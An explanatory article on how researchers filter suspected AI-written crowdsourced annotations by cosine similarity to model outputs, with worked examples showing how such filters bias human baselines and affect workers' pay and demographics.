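# Removing suspected AI-written annotations by their similarity to model outputs, and the bias this creates

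## Human annotations, AI use by workers and the similarity filter

An annotation is a label, rating or written answer that someone is paid to provide for a dataset or study. Researchers often buy annotations through crowdsourcing, in which large numbers of strangers take on small jobs in online marketplaces. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, some of these workers have had a large language model, the kind of program that writes ChatGPT's answers, do the work for them. This causes contamination, meaning that data that should come from people contain answers that a model produced, wholly or in part.

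One common remedy is the similarity filter, which removes answers that closely resemble a model's answers to the same question. The filter catches text that workers have pasted from a chatbot, but it also removes answers from people who worked without help and happen to think or write much as the model does. The remaining answers are less like the model's than human answers really are, so the filter creates part of the difference that a researcher then finds between people and models.

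### What the answers are for, and who gives them

Much of the demand for human annotations comes from machine learning. A program that sorts texts into categories learns from examples that people have already sorted. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) lists judging relevance, tagging sentiment and assigning topics as the usual tasks. Chatbot developers also need people's preferences. For *Alignment Tampering* (2026), 20 workers each went through 50 prompts, read four AI answers to each one and picked the best and the worst. A model had already done the same labelling, and the researchers wanted to check whether its preferences were an artefact, which they can't do if the workers ask a model too.

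*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, mainly from natural language processing. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 58% had done so to evaluate model outputs, 45% to code material for qualitative analysis and 38% to train models. About a third had run opinion surveys, and slightly more had run behavioural or cognitive studies.

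For the filter, the most important use of human annotations is as a human baseline, the results against which researchers compare a model's. An audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) covers 101 benchmark reports for models that handle images and text. Of these, 49 give a human baseline and 47 quantify it. Only one states a time limit for participants, and only one gives the screen resolution, so readers often know little about how researchers measured the baseline.

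For two decades the best-known supplier was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which paid people a few cents at a time for work that computers could not do. Jeff Bezos called it "artificial artificial intelligence" (The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, 2026). It closed permanently on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026), but a lot of existing data still comes from it. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 47% of the experienced researchers had used it, and 53% had used Prolific, a platform that specialises in research participants.

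Prolific describes its identity checks and bot detection in *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, and offers to refund double the cost of a submission that its bot check identifies as non-human. The offer concerns automated agents, and a verified person using a chatbot in another window would still pass the identity checks. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) compares another supplier, CloudResearch, with Mechanical Turk, Prolific and two other sources of participants.

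### Why workers turn to models, and for what

Crowd workers paid a fixed sum per task earn more per hour if they finish sooner. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, asked 720 Prolific workers to summarise scientific abstracts, a laborious task that a model can do easily. Those who later admitted using a model had spent 21.9% less time on the task. Many crowd workers already use plug-ins and web services to raise their earnings, so using a chatbot fits their existing habits.

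Money is not the only reason workers use AI. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, reports on a survey of around 800 Prolific users in which the most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts. Many also said they used it when the instructions were unclear. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 workers with their Prolific records. They found AI help more often in longer and better-paid tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that workers use it to rush through low-paid ones. The workers also ran little risk, since researchers approved 99.6% of the submissions with AI help, including all 60 with a payment decision where the visible instructions had forbidden it. The extent of AI use is still disputed,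 with estimates ranging from 1% of submissions across all kinds of studies to about a third of the texts in a summarising task.

*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuum of AI help. Towards one end is partial mediation, where a person uses a model for part of the task, such as translation, wording or advice. At the other is full delegation, where an AI agent controls the browser, reads the instructions, clicks through the consent form and fills in every answer. In the records that Sehgal and colleagues examined, 40% of the assisted submissions contained a single exchange with ChatGPT, which suggests that many workers wanted help with just one answer.

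When people use AI to polish their own text, the wording changes but the opinion mostly stays the same. This may do little harm in a survey of views on a new tax, but in a study of tone or vocabulary it spoils what the researcher wants to measure. Janet Xu, one of the researchers behind the survey that Zulkey describes, distinguishes people who get help expressing a view from those who borrow the model's account of what other people think. Borrowed views damage any study of attitudes, because the researcher records a general tendency as an individual's view.

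AI use also distorts tests of human ability. If workers put reading-comprehension questions to ChatGPT, the human baseline becomes a score for people with ChatGPT. Researchers sometimes want a baseline like this. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) let 424 Prolific workers use the internet and AI tools to look for information, provided they did not rely on AI exclusively, so its baseline should not be read as a score for people working alone. Full delegation to AI is worse than either case, because it removes the person from a study of people, and a single operator can send agents through many studies at once.

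Researchers are divided about how strict to be. Of the 120 who gave Velutharambath and colleagues an opinion, 11.7% thought AI use in crowdsourcing was never acceptable. About half named situations in which some help was fine, most often editing and grammar, and a third pointed to studies of AI use itself, where the model is part of the design. Veselovsky and colleagues propose asking whether the data should represent human behaviour, preferences and opinions, and whether the diversity of the responses matters. AI use could do the most damage to studies where both are true. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) ranks settings by their exposure to AI contamination, with text-rich tasks at the highest risk and supervised or identity-vetted ones lower.

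Models can also influence annotations that people write themselves, an effect Rilla and colleagues call spillover. People change their behavior because they have been exposed to models or expect to encounter one in the study. Rilla and colleagues cite evidence that spoken language has shifted since ChatGPT's release. Some participants may therefore adopt a model's phrasing without consulting it, while others avoid phrases that might look machine-made. Both habits make similarity to model outputs a less reliable sign of authorship.

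### How a similarity filter works

*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) describes the method in detail. The researcher first asks a model the survey question many times and keeps the outputs as reference answers. Zhang and colleagues used four OpenAI models at five temperatures each (temperature controls how random the word choice is), which gave 20 reference answers per question.

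An embedding program then turns every reference answer and every collected answer into a vector, a long list of numbers. Developers train such programs so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, two at right angles score 0, and negative scores are possible.

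Each worker's answer x now has one similarity to every reference answer r₁, r₂ and so on. The filter keeps only the highest:

score(x) = the largest of cos(x, r₁), cos(x, r₂), …

The highest similarity value makes more sense than the average, because someone who pastes from a chatbot pastes one reply, and one close match is enough to reveal it. But with the highest value, adding reference answers can raise a person's score and never lower it, so a more thorough search for copied text also puts more honest answers at risk of removal.

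The last step is to set a threshold above which the filter deletes answers. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.7 to 0.9 and counted the answers that scored above each, without deleting them. One answer, which scored 0.95, was a paragraph on cyberbullying by AI systems that shared its argument and several phrases with a reference answer. Another began with an offer to assist and asked for more context, which is plainly chatbot text, but it scored −0.07, so a filter that deletes only high-scoring answers would keep it.

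Suppose a survey asks, "Should the city close its centre to cars? Say why." The embedding program returns only two numbers per text, and the model's two reference answers have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates. The threshold is 0.9.

| Worker's answer | How the worker produced it | Vector | Cosine with first reference | Cosine with second reference | Score | Outcome |
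|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: "Yes. Cleaner air, and my kids could cross the road." | Unaided | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.96 | Deleted |
| Ben: "Yes, it would significantly improve urban air quality." | Pasted from a chatbot | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 | Deleted |
| Cleo: "No. My mother can't walk from the bus to her dentist." | Unaided | (0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Kept |

The filter correctly flagged Ben's answer, which he wrote with AI. It also flagged Ana's answer, which she wrote herself, so this is a false positive. Their similarity scores don't distinguish the two answers, and raising the threshold enough to keep Ana's would also keep Ben's.

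### Detectors, matching labels and process data

Researchers have other ways to look for AI use, which fail differently from the similarity filter. One is a detector trained on both human and model text. Veselovsky and colleagues trained theirs on human summaries from before language models became widespread and on summaries from ChatGPT and GPT-4. For each new summary, the detector returned a probability that a model had written it. The similarity filter uses only model outputs for comparison, so it measures how close an answer is to them without measuring how close human answers usually are. When a question has an obvious answer, nearly everyone's answer is close to the model's, and the filter can flag human answers as AI-written. A detector can make the same kind of mistake, but its training does include examples of human writing to compare with the model text.

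Multiple-choice labels contain no free text to turn into vectors. A researcher can instead count how often a worker picks the same option as the model, but on an easy item a careful worker and a good model will both pick the right one. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that agreement between models and human coders closely tracks agreement among the coders themselves, so a high match is weak evidence of AI use. According to Sehgal and colleagues, Prolific's optional detector of AI assistance screens only open-ended questions, while about half of the assisted submissions they observed involved choices, ratings or exact answers.

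Process data are records of how an answer was entered, such as keystrokes, pasting and switching tabs. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), in which crowd workers labelled posts about well-being, used a check that flagged anyone who selected and copied the text of an item. Of the people who began the study, 38% were flagged during screening and excluded; in the main task, only the flagged annotations were dropped. This filter is content-blind, meaning that it excludes answers regardless of what they say. It will sometimes catch people who copied a sentence for an innocent reason, and such errors could fall more on some groups than on others, but the rule does not single out people who agree with the model.

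### The circularity, and the opposite error

Suppose no worker in a study used a model. Their answers would still vary in how similar they were to the model's, because some people hold common opinions and state them plainly, and others do not. The similarity filter would remove the most similar answers. A researcher who then compared the remaining people with the model would find them further from it than the full group was, because the filter had removed every answer that scored above the threshold.

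The researcher treats resemblance to the model as proof of AI use, then uses the remaining answers to measure how much people resemble the model, so the filter partly determines the result. In the invented survey, the two people who wrote their own answers have an average score of 0.88. After filtering, only Cleo is left, and the human average falls to 0.80. The filter can also bias comparisons that don't use the same vectors. If people who write like the model also tend to share its opinions or get the same test items right, removing them shifts those results too.

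Keeping AI-written answers also creates bias. With Ben's pasted answer included, the average in the example is 0.91, which makes people look more like the model than they are. *Just Be Human* (2026), which tests a way of telling people from models that impersonate them, openly accepts this risk. Of 1,000 Prolific recruits, the researchers excluded 86 for failed attention checks, missing or incomplete answers, or completion times that were too short or too long. They excluded no one for sounding like a model. Any AI answers among the remaining 914 would make the two groups harder to separate, so any resulting error would make the reported performance too low.

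That argument holds for a claim that people and models differ. If the claim is that a model matches people, contamination makes the match look closer than it is. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) suggests how large this effect could be. In an experiment with 410 annotators, workers who saw a model's suggested labels adopted many of them. Models graded against those labels had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) as much as 0.56 higher on some labels than when graded against labels from an unassisted crowd. Those workers were shown suggestions by design, so the figure does not directly apply to people who secretly consult a chatbot. Whether keeping AI-assisted answers does more damage than filtering them out depends on how many there are and on how many people write like a model unaided.

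## What researchers do with suspected answers

Researchers have to decide what to do with suspicious answers, usually without knowing how many answers in a dataset are AI-written or how many people write like a model unaided. Velutharambath and colleagues asked researchers what they do. Of the 100 respondents who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers they took to be AI-written. The other 56 may have had cleaner data or missed the problem. Researchers with over five years' experience reported such answers more often (60%) than those with one or two years, perhaps because they are better at spotting them or have run more studies.

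An AI-like style made 63.6% of the 44 researchers suspicious, and just as many cited unusually fast completion. Text that was too fluent or too generic was a sign for 43.2%. High similarity across workers was a sign for 31.8%, and the same share had found leftover formatting marks of the kind chatbots produce. A further sign, noticed by 29.5%, was close resemblance to known model output, which is a similarity filter done by eye. Only five researchers (11.4%) had used an automated detector. Workers told nine researchers outright that they had used AI.

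A worker's admission of using AI is good evidence, and so is a stray formatting mark. Style and similarity to model outputs are weaker evidence, because a fluent person with common opinions will show them too. Even so, 56.8% of the 44 researchers excluded suspected answers from their data. Some kept the answers with a label (27.3%), analyzed them separately (25%) or left them in unchanged (13.6%), and respondents could name more than one of these. Some researchers also acted against the workers: 38.6% rejected submissions and 38.6% blocked people from further tasks, while 29.5% took no action.

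These are self-reports from volunteers. The team recruited heavily among researchers who had recently published in computational linguistics, and those who already worried about AI use had more reason to reply. Even in a random sample of 44, the margin of error on the 56.8% would be about 15 percentage points. So exclusion is evidently common in this community, but the exact share is unreliable, and psychologists or sociologists may behave differently.

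Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself. Velutharambath and colleagues kept them in the sample but excluded them from the analysis of written answers about the effects of AI on research. They relied on what these people disclosed, so they excluded nobody for writing answers that resembled a chatbot's.

### Why researchers filter

Researchers have good reasons to want to exclude AI-written answers. When Velutharambath and colleagues asked them how such text affects research, they raised concerns about the validity of results in 29 of 127 replies, and in 24 they said that answers become more alike. Thirty-one of the 44 had taken precautions such as warnings, attention checks or disabling copy and paste before they resorted to deletion, but still found answers that they believed a model had written.

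AI-written answers can seriously damage studies of personal experience. In *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys*, De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2025) examined two Prolific surveys, one of software developers and one of low-income students in the Global South. Three students told almost the same story: a poor background, trouble getting a laptop or a connection, one telling moment and a lesson in resilience. If a model wrote these, the researchers would be recording hardships that nobody lived through. They might also mistake the similarity between the stories for a strong pattern and stop looking.

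### What counts as evidence

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) used a standard similarity filter in *From tools to thieves*. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked nearly 13,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". They disabled copying and pasting, but participants could still retype a short metaphor from another window. So they also gave ChatGPT variations of the question 100 times and dropped any answer whose cosine similarity to at least one of the 100 replies was above 0.85. The filter removed 276 answers, or 2.3%, and left 11,790.

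Short answers are especially likely to match by chance. A long paragraph involves many choices, and two writers will probably differ on some of them. Suppose one person in ten makes the same choice as the model each time. One in ten will then match an answer with one choice, but only one in a thousand will match an answer with three independent choices. A metaphor has one main choice, the thing to compare AI with, and people choose from a small set. Cheng and colleagues sorted 10,629 of their metaphors into 20 groups, and the two largest, tools and brains, each held about a tenth of the answers. Over 100 replies, ChatGPT has many chances to produce the popular ones.

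The form also supplied some of the wording, since everyone's sentence started the same way. Before grouping the metaphors, the team deleted words such as "AI" so that the groups would reflect meaning rather than shared phrasing, but it doesn't mention doing this for the filter. People could still differ in what they wrote after "because", and a threshold of 0.85 will spare many who picked the same noun as ChatGPT. But someone who wrote "AI is like a professor because it always has the answer", an answer the filter kept, could easily have matched a reference answer without using ChatGPT.

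From the remaining metaphors, Cheng and colleagues concluded that Americans mostly see AI as warm and competent. Over the period, human-like metaphors became 34% more common and the warmth score rose by 41%. Losing 2.3% of the answers is too little to overturn this broad picture. If all 276 deleted answers had compared AI to a brain, that group's share would have been 12% instead of 10%. The deletions could matter more for rarer metaphors, since only 57 people called AI a thief and 210 compared it to an animal. They could also shift the trends if the filter removed more answers in some months than in others. The paper gives only the total number removed, and its limitations section doesn't discuss the filter.

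Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, wanted more than resemblance before they excluded anyone. They paid people in the European Union £11 to write a story of about 300 words on how generative AI might harm the news. A story got a flag for each of these signs:

- GPTZero, a commercial detector, put the chance of AI authorship at 50% or more.
- The participant took less than 20 minutes to write it.
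- The participant spent less than two minutes on the instructions.
- It resembled the stories that the researchers had got from ChatGPT with the same task.

Two flags meant exclusion. Of the 136 stories that were on topic, 17 went and 119 stayed.

Requiring two signs protects honest writers only if the signs go wrong for different reasons. If each of the four signs independently flagged one honest person in ten, about a third of honest people would get at least one flag, but only one in twenty would get two or more. But GPTZero and the researchers' own reading both respond to the text, so a person who writes tidy, predictable prose could be flagged by both. Someone who reads quickly may well write quickly too, which could produce two flags for time. The rule works best when a flag for the text coincides with a flag for time, but Kieslich and colleagues report only the total, so it is unclear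 how many of the 17 cases had both kinds.

In the software engineering surveys, researchers first became suspicious when answers gave them a feeling of déjà vu. Two of them read all the open answers, compared them with one another and judged 49 to be false or AI-generated. Scribbr's commercial detector then rated 38 of these as fully AI-written, four as partly AI-written and seven as not AI-written. De Souza Santos and colleagues reexamined those seven, found the same structure as in the rest and suggested that participants had edited the generated text.

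That may be what happened, but by this reasoning no score could clear a suspect, because a high score confirms the suspicion and a score of zero is taken as a sign that the worker hid their use of AI. The team also reports scores only for the 49 suspects, and without scores for the answers it accepted, readers can't tell whether 38 out of 49 is unusual. Commercial detectors also make mistakes.

Some of the similarity may have come from the survey. The developers had to describe a specific situation in which they used a model for a programming task. The researchers found it telling that a participant in South Africa and another in the United States both described a problem, explained how ChatGPT helped and reflected on the benefit, but anyone would answer the question in more or less that order. The team had also recruited the students because they had low incomes, so it isn't surprising that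 several wrote about money and bad internet connections. Other overlaps are harder to explain, such as two students both beginning with the words "Growing up, I was always fascinated by" and going on to mention solving real-world problems.

People seem to come under suspicion for giving either too much detail or too little. Among the developers, the team saw overly detailed task descriptions as a sign of AI text. In *Academic Integrity and Emotional Responses to Inappropriate LLM Use*, a survey about students' misuse of AI in coursework, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) excluded answers that were generic and lacked detail about the situation. Both chatbots and people can write either kind of text, so a reader who treats either as a warning sign can end up suspecting many honest answers.

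### When the rule was set, and who can check it

Researchers who choose a rule after seeing the data can unintentionally choose one that removes the answers they find inconvenient. Cheng and colleagues say in a footnote that they chose a threshold of 0.85 after inspecting by hand how similar the metaphors were at different values. This is a sensible way to find the point at which two metaphors begin to mean the same thing, but it can't show who wrote them. For that, the team would have needed to check how many metaphors known to come from unaided people scored above 0.85.

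Kieslich and colleagues set their time limits using workshops and pre-tests held before the main survey, so the limits didn't depend on the stories they were later applied to. They also tried a statistical cut-off on the collected times, but dropped it because it came out below zero. Their fourth sign has no stated threshold because it rested on the researchers' impressions. In the software engineering study, the researchers derived their criteria from the suspicious answers themselves, which makes sense for exploratory work, but the same answers can't then be used to test the criteria.

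The studies rank differently on openness. De Souza Santos and colleagues put all 49 excluded answers online, with notes on which ones resemble each other, so readers can judge the exclusions for themselves. Cheng and colleagues published their code and dataset, and their rule is exact enough for others to repeat, but the paper doesn't quote any of the 276 deleted metaphors. A few examples would have helped readers judge whether these were elaborate copies or just people saying that AI is like a brain. Nobody could fully repeat the exclusions by Kieslich and colleagues, because one of the four signs they used was a personal judgement.

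Even the number of answers removed can differ between papers on the same survey. *Academic Integrity and Emotional Responses* reports removing 32 of 148 student answers for signs of AI or low authenticity, which left 116. A later paper by the same group describes what is evidently the same survey, with the same 116 students remaining, but reports removing 29 of 145. A third paper on these students, *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education* (de Souza Santos, Destefanis and colleagues, 2026), lists the exclusion criteria but not how many answers were removed.

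### Comparing results before and after

Velutharambath and colleagues advise researchers to report their results both with and without the excluded answers. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues did this for four surveys in *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026). Two researchers had marked 98 of 487 participants as suspicious. The share ranged from 7% in a survey of professionals to 31% in one about safe spaces in education. Removing these participants mostly shifted the percentages in the results by a few points, and the team judged the numerical results fairly stable.

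The removals did not fall evenly, though. In all three surveys with figures on ethnicity, the share of Black participants went down. The published percentages are precise enough to work back to the number of people:

| Survey | Black participants removed | Other participants removed |
|---|---|---|
| Technology education in the Global South | 16 of 58 (28%) | 3 of 23 (13%) |
| Student cheating with AI | 16 of 43 (37%) | 13 of 102 (13%) |
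| Safe spaces in education | 16 of 41 (39%) | 25 of 92 (27%) |

Chance could explain the gap in the first or third survey taken alone, but could hardly explain the gap in the cheating survey. Black participants in these samples may have used AI more often, or the two readers may have been quicker to suspect their writing, for example if more Black participants had learned a formal style of English at school. The data fit either explanation. The authors accept that their procedure may produce false positives, and if many of the people removed were honest, removing them distorted the dataset. Comparing results before and after removal can measure the filter's effect, but not establish which results are right.

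The written answers changed more than the numbers. Many of the removed answers in the Global South survey were vivid accounts of power cuts and unreliable internet, including one from a student who described spending the night in a library. Without them, the same themes remained, but the hardship looked less extreme. The cheating survey was about the misuse of AI, and people who let a chatbot fill in a survey are probably also among those who rely on it most for coursework. Even a perfect filter would therefore remove some of the people the study was about.

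### Refusing to pay

Prolific's *What to do with flagged responses* distinguishes dropping an answer from the analysis, which costs the worker nothing, from rejecting the submission, which withholds payment. According to Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?*, the techniques it suggests for spotting AI use can inform exclusions but are not in themselves grounds for rejection. A researcher can therefore exclude a suspected answer and still pay someone who may have done the work.

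A wrongly rejected worker loses a fee, and according to Prolific's *Product Updates*, rejections also directly affect a participant's access to future studies. Researchers also screen workers by approval rate. For an experiment on AI use in surveys, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, admitted only workers with a rate above 98%. Someone with one rejection in 50 submissions has a rate of exactly 98% and would be excluded. If researchers reject people for writing like a model, those people will be missing from later studies, including studies that use no filter. Blocking a worker also removes them from the researcher's own future samples.

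When few people cheat, a fair share of those flagged by even an accurate check will be honest. Prolific's checks record how a worker completes a study, not what the worker writes, and *What are authenticity checks?* puts wrong flags at 0.6% of genuine submissions. Suppose that 1% of submissions involve AI help, as in the records that Sehgal and colleagues examined, and that a check with this error rate catches all of them. Out of 1,000 submissions, it would flag ten correctly and about six wrongly. A researcher who withheld payment for all 16 would be treating about six honest people as cheats.

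Rejection over AI use seems to be rare. In the records that Sehgal and colleagues examined, researchers approved submissions with ChatGPT help about as often as those without it. Of the researchers who had noticed AI use, 38.6% told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had rejected submissions. The two findings are compatible because a single rejection in a career was enough to count.

One argument for being stricter is that a ban on AI has no force if workers get paid whatever they do. One of the researchers who replied to Velutharambath and colleagues suggested warning workers that AI-written answers would earn them less. Paying less is reasonable when the evidence is strong, as when a worker admits using AI or submits a chatbot's offer to help. It's much harder to defend when the only evidence is that an answer sounds like ChatGPT, because the worker has no obvious way to prove they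 wrote it.

Paying everyone is also cheap. Xu and Malkin paid all 250 participants $1.25 or $2.50 each, depending on the length of the survey, whether or not they suspected AI use. They had expected 5% to 35% of participants to use a model. Even at 35%, with everyone paid the higher rate, paying the suspected participants would have cost about $220.

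## How far a similarity filter can shift a human baseline

Paying people for dropped answers is fair to them, but the answers are still missing from the data. How much this distorts a human baseline depends on how many answers resemble the model's and how unevenly the filter deletes them. With plausible numbers, filtering can move a baseline from too close to the model to too far from it by about the same amount.

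### From the raw share to the filtered share

A model-like answer is one that is close to what a model would give, whoever wrote it. Let m be the share of model-like answers in the raw data, f the share of these that the filter removes, and g the share of the other answers that it removes. The model-like answers that survive make up m(1 − f) of everything collected, and the other survivors make up (1 − m)(1 − g). So

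filtered share = m(1 − f) / [m(1 − f) + (1 − m)(1 − g)]

The formula is easier to read in odds, meaning the ratio of model-like answers to other answers. Filtering multiplies the odds by (1 − f)/(1 − g). If f and g are equal, the share of model-like answers does not change. But a similarity filter is designed to make f larger than g, so it lowers that share even when nobody in the study used AI.

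Suppose a survey puts a question to 1,000 workers, 200 of whom use AI. Of the 800 who don't, 40% give the same answer as the model, and the researcher wants to estimate this percentage. Of the AI users, 95% submit the model's answer. The filter removes 60% of the answers that match the model's and 2% of the rest. Assume these rates are the same for both groups, since the filter uses only the answers.

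| Answers | Collected | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-like, unaided | 320 | 192 | 128 |
| Model-like, with AI | 190 | 114 | 76 |
| Other, unaided | 480 | 9.6 | 470.4 |
| Other, with AI | 10 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 315.8 | 684.2 |

(The fractions of a person are averages over many such surveys.)

In the raw data, 510 of 1,000 answers (51%) are model-like, which is 11 points too high. After filtering, 204 of the roughly 684 remaining answers (29.8%) are model-like, which is 10 points too low. The filter deletes nearly a third of the sample and replaces an overestimate with an underestimate of about the same size. About 64% of the deleted answers came from people who had worked without help, and one in eight of the remaining answers is still AI-written.

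With g still at 2%, a gentler filter that removed about 37% of the model-like answers would bring the share back to exactly 40%. But calculating that 37% requires the true human share, which is what the survey is meant to measure. The result would also be correct only because two errors cancel out. The filter would delete about 119 honest model-like answers and leave in about 119 AI-written ones, which would replace them in the count.

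The next table applies the same invented filter at different levels of AI use. The true human share is 40% in every row.

| Workers using AI | Raw share | Filtered share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 21.4% |
| 1% | 40.6% | 21.8% |
| 10% | 45.5% | 25.4% |
| 20% | 51.0% | 29.8% |
| One third | 58.3% | 36.4% |
| Half | 67.5% | 45.9% |

If 1% of workers use AI, the raw data are off by about half a point and the filtered data by 18. If a third do, these errors are nearly reversed, and the filter is well worth using. The true value lies between the raw and filtered figures in most rows, but in the last row both are too high because the filter misses so many AI answers. Reporting both figures therefore doesn't always give a range that contains the true value.

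### The condition for an unbiased filter

A filter can delete a lot of honest people without biasing the baseline, provided it deletes them evenly. Take only the unaided workers, and let h be the share of them who give the model-like answer. If the filter deletes a share a of these people and a share b of the others, the same formula gives

human share after filtering = h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + (1 − h)(1 − b)]

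When a and b are equal, this is simply h. A filter that threw out a third of the honest workers at random would waste money and make the estimate less precise, but the estimate would still be centred on the right value. So the condition is that, among unaided people, being flagged is unrelated to the trait measured. (The filter must also catch most of the AI answers, or there is no point in using it.)

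The size of the bias follows from a simple identity, which holds for any trait with an average:

shift in the average = share of people deleted × (average of those kept − average of those deleted)

The filter shifts the human baseline only slightly if it removes few honest annotators, or if the honest annotators it removes are much like the ones it keeps.

Suppose a better filter removes 90% of the model-like AI answers in the invented survey, 5% of the model-like human ones and nothing else. It keeps 304 honest model-like answers, 19 AI-written ones and all 490 others, so the model-like share is 323 out of 813, or 39.7%. Strictly speaking, this filter still fails the condition, because every honest answer it deletes agrees with the model. The remaining honest answers alone would give 38.8%, and the leftover AI answers happen to push the share back up. But the error is tiny, and only 16 of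 the 187 deleted answers are honest.

This filter removes about 37% of all model-like answers, almost the same proportion as the ideal version of the crude filter, but most of the answers it removes come from AI users. Targeting them this way requires evidence besides similarity. Similarity alone would be enough only where pasted text is much closer to the reference answers than anything people write themselves. A record of pasting might help if honest workers who agree with the model paste no more often than honest workers who don't.

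A similarity filter can bias one estimate and barely affect another, depending on whether the people it removes differ from the rest on the trait being measured. Removing people who write formal, well-organised paragraphs will probably do little to an estimate of how many people own a bicycle. It will make people's writing seem less formal than it is, and it may bias an estimate of their opinions if education affects both opinions and writing style.

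*Just Be Human* shows how to keep the screening of participants separate from the answers under study. Its participants answered 11 questions on cognitive biases, and a classifier uses these answers to tell people from models. An attention check was mixed in with the questions in random order, but the classifier never used it. Excluding people who fail such a check doesn't depend on the answers under study. It could still shift the baseline, since inattentive people may have different cognitive biases, but it doesn't remove anyone for reasoning like a model.

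### Similarity as a matter of degree

So far, this section has treated each answer as either model-like or not. Many studies instead report how similar people's answers are to a model's on average, with the same kind of score that the filter uses. Bias is then unavoidable, because the filter removes people for scoring high on what the study measures.

Suppose nobody in a study used AI, and that people's similarity scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.12. (These numbers are invented too.) The filter deletes every answer above 0.75. This cut-off lies z = (0.75 − 0.60)/0.12 = 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. Write Φ(z) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below z, and φ(z) for the height of the bell curve there. Then

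share deleted = 1 − Φ(1.25) = 10.6%

mean after filtering = 0.60 − 0.12 × φ(1.25)/Φ(1.25) = 0.60 − 0.0245 = 0.5755

The identity gives the same result. The deleted people averaged about 0.807 and the remaining ones 0.5755, and 10.6% of that difference is 0.0245.

How much a shift of 0.0245 matters depends on the original gap between people and the model. If fresh answers from the model score 0.80 on average, the gap grows from 0.20 to 0.2245, or by about 12%, and the conclusion will still hold. If they average 0.62, the gap more than doubles. The filter also makes people look more uniform on this scale, since removing the highest scores reduces the standard deviation from 0.12 to about 0.10.

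A larger sample reduces the standard error of the mean (the typical size of the chance error) but not the shift, so a researcher with a large sample will be very confident in a wrong estimate. With 100 people, the standard error is 0.012 and the shift is about two standard errors, compared with about twenty for 10,000 people.

Simulations of a related practice confirm this. Karch (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, generated data for two groups that differed by 0.8 standard deviations and then deleted every value too far from the overall mean. In one set-up, with normal data, a sample size of 250 and a cut-off of two standard deviations, the estimated difference was 18% too small, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only 56% of the time. In another set-up, the estimate was 16% too small at every sample size, while interval coverage fell from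 86% in the smallest samples to zero in the largest.

Karch's deletion rule ignored which group a value came from, so a researcher could not have used it to favour a hypothesis deliberately. Fixing a similarity filter's threshold in advance likewise stops a researcher from tuning it, but the filter will still remove the people whose annotations most resemble the model's.

The filter can also bias the averages of traits it doesn't measure. If a trait has a correlation of ρ with similarity among unaided people, and the relation is roughly linear, the filter in this example shifts the trait's average by about 0.2 × ρ standard deviations. A correlation of 0.5 gives a shift of about 0.1 standard deviations. The filter leaves the average unbiased when the correlation is zero.

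### Why more reference answers catch more people

A filter that scores each answer by its closest match gives every reference answer a chance to catch an honest person. Suppose that an honest answer has a chance q of exceeding the threshold against any single reference answer, and that there are k independent reference answers. The chance that at least one of them flags it is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 0.5%, the formula gives a flag rate among honest people of 9.5% with 20 reference answers and 39% with 100. The true rate will usually grow more slowly, because a model often repeats itself and its answers aren't independent. But researchers who want to catch more copied text try to vary the reference answers, which brings the true rate closer to the formula's. When Zhang and colleagues asked their models for answers with different sentiments, the share of human answers from 2021, before ChatGPT,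 that scored above 0.7 rose from 11.0% to 17.9%.

To find how much of the range of human writing a model can reproduce, Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured the share of human answers that had at least one model output nearby. A filter that used the same outputs as references and the same distance as its threshold would delete exactly those answers. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased the share from 21% to 50% for unusual uses of an object, and from 40% to 53% for Harry Potter fan fiction. Pooling the outputs of several models raised it further, but each new model added less, because most of the human answers near its outputs were already near an earlier model's.

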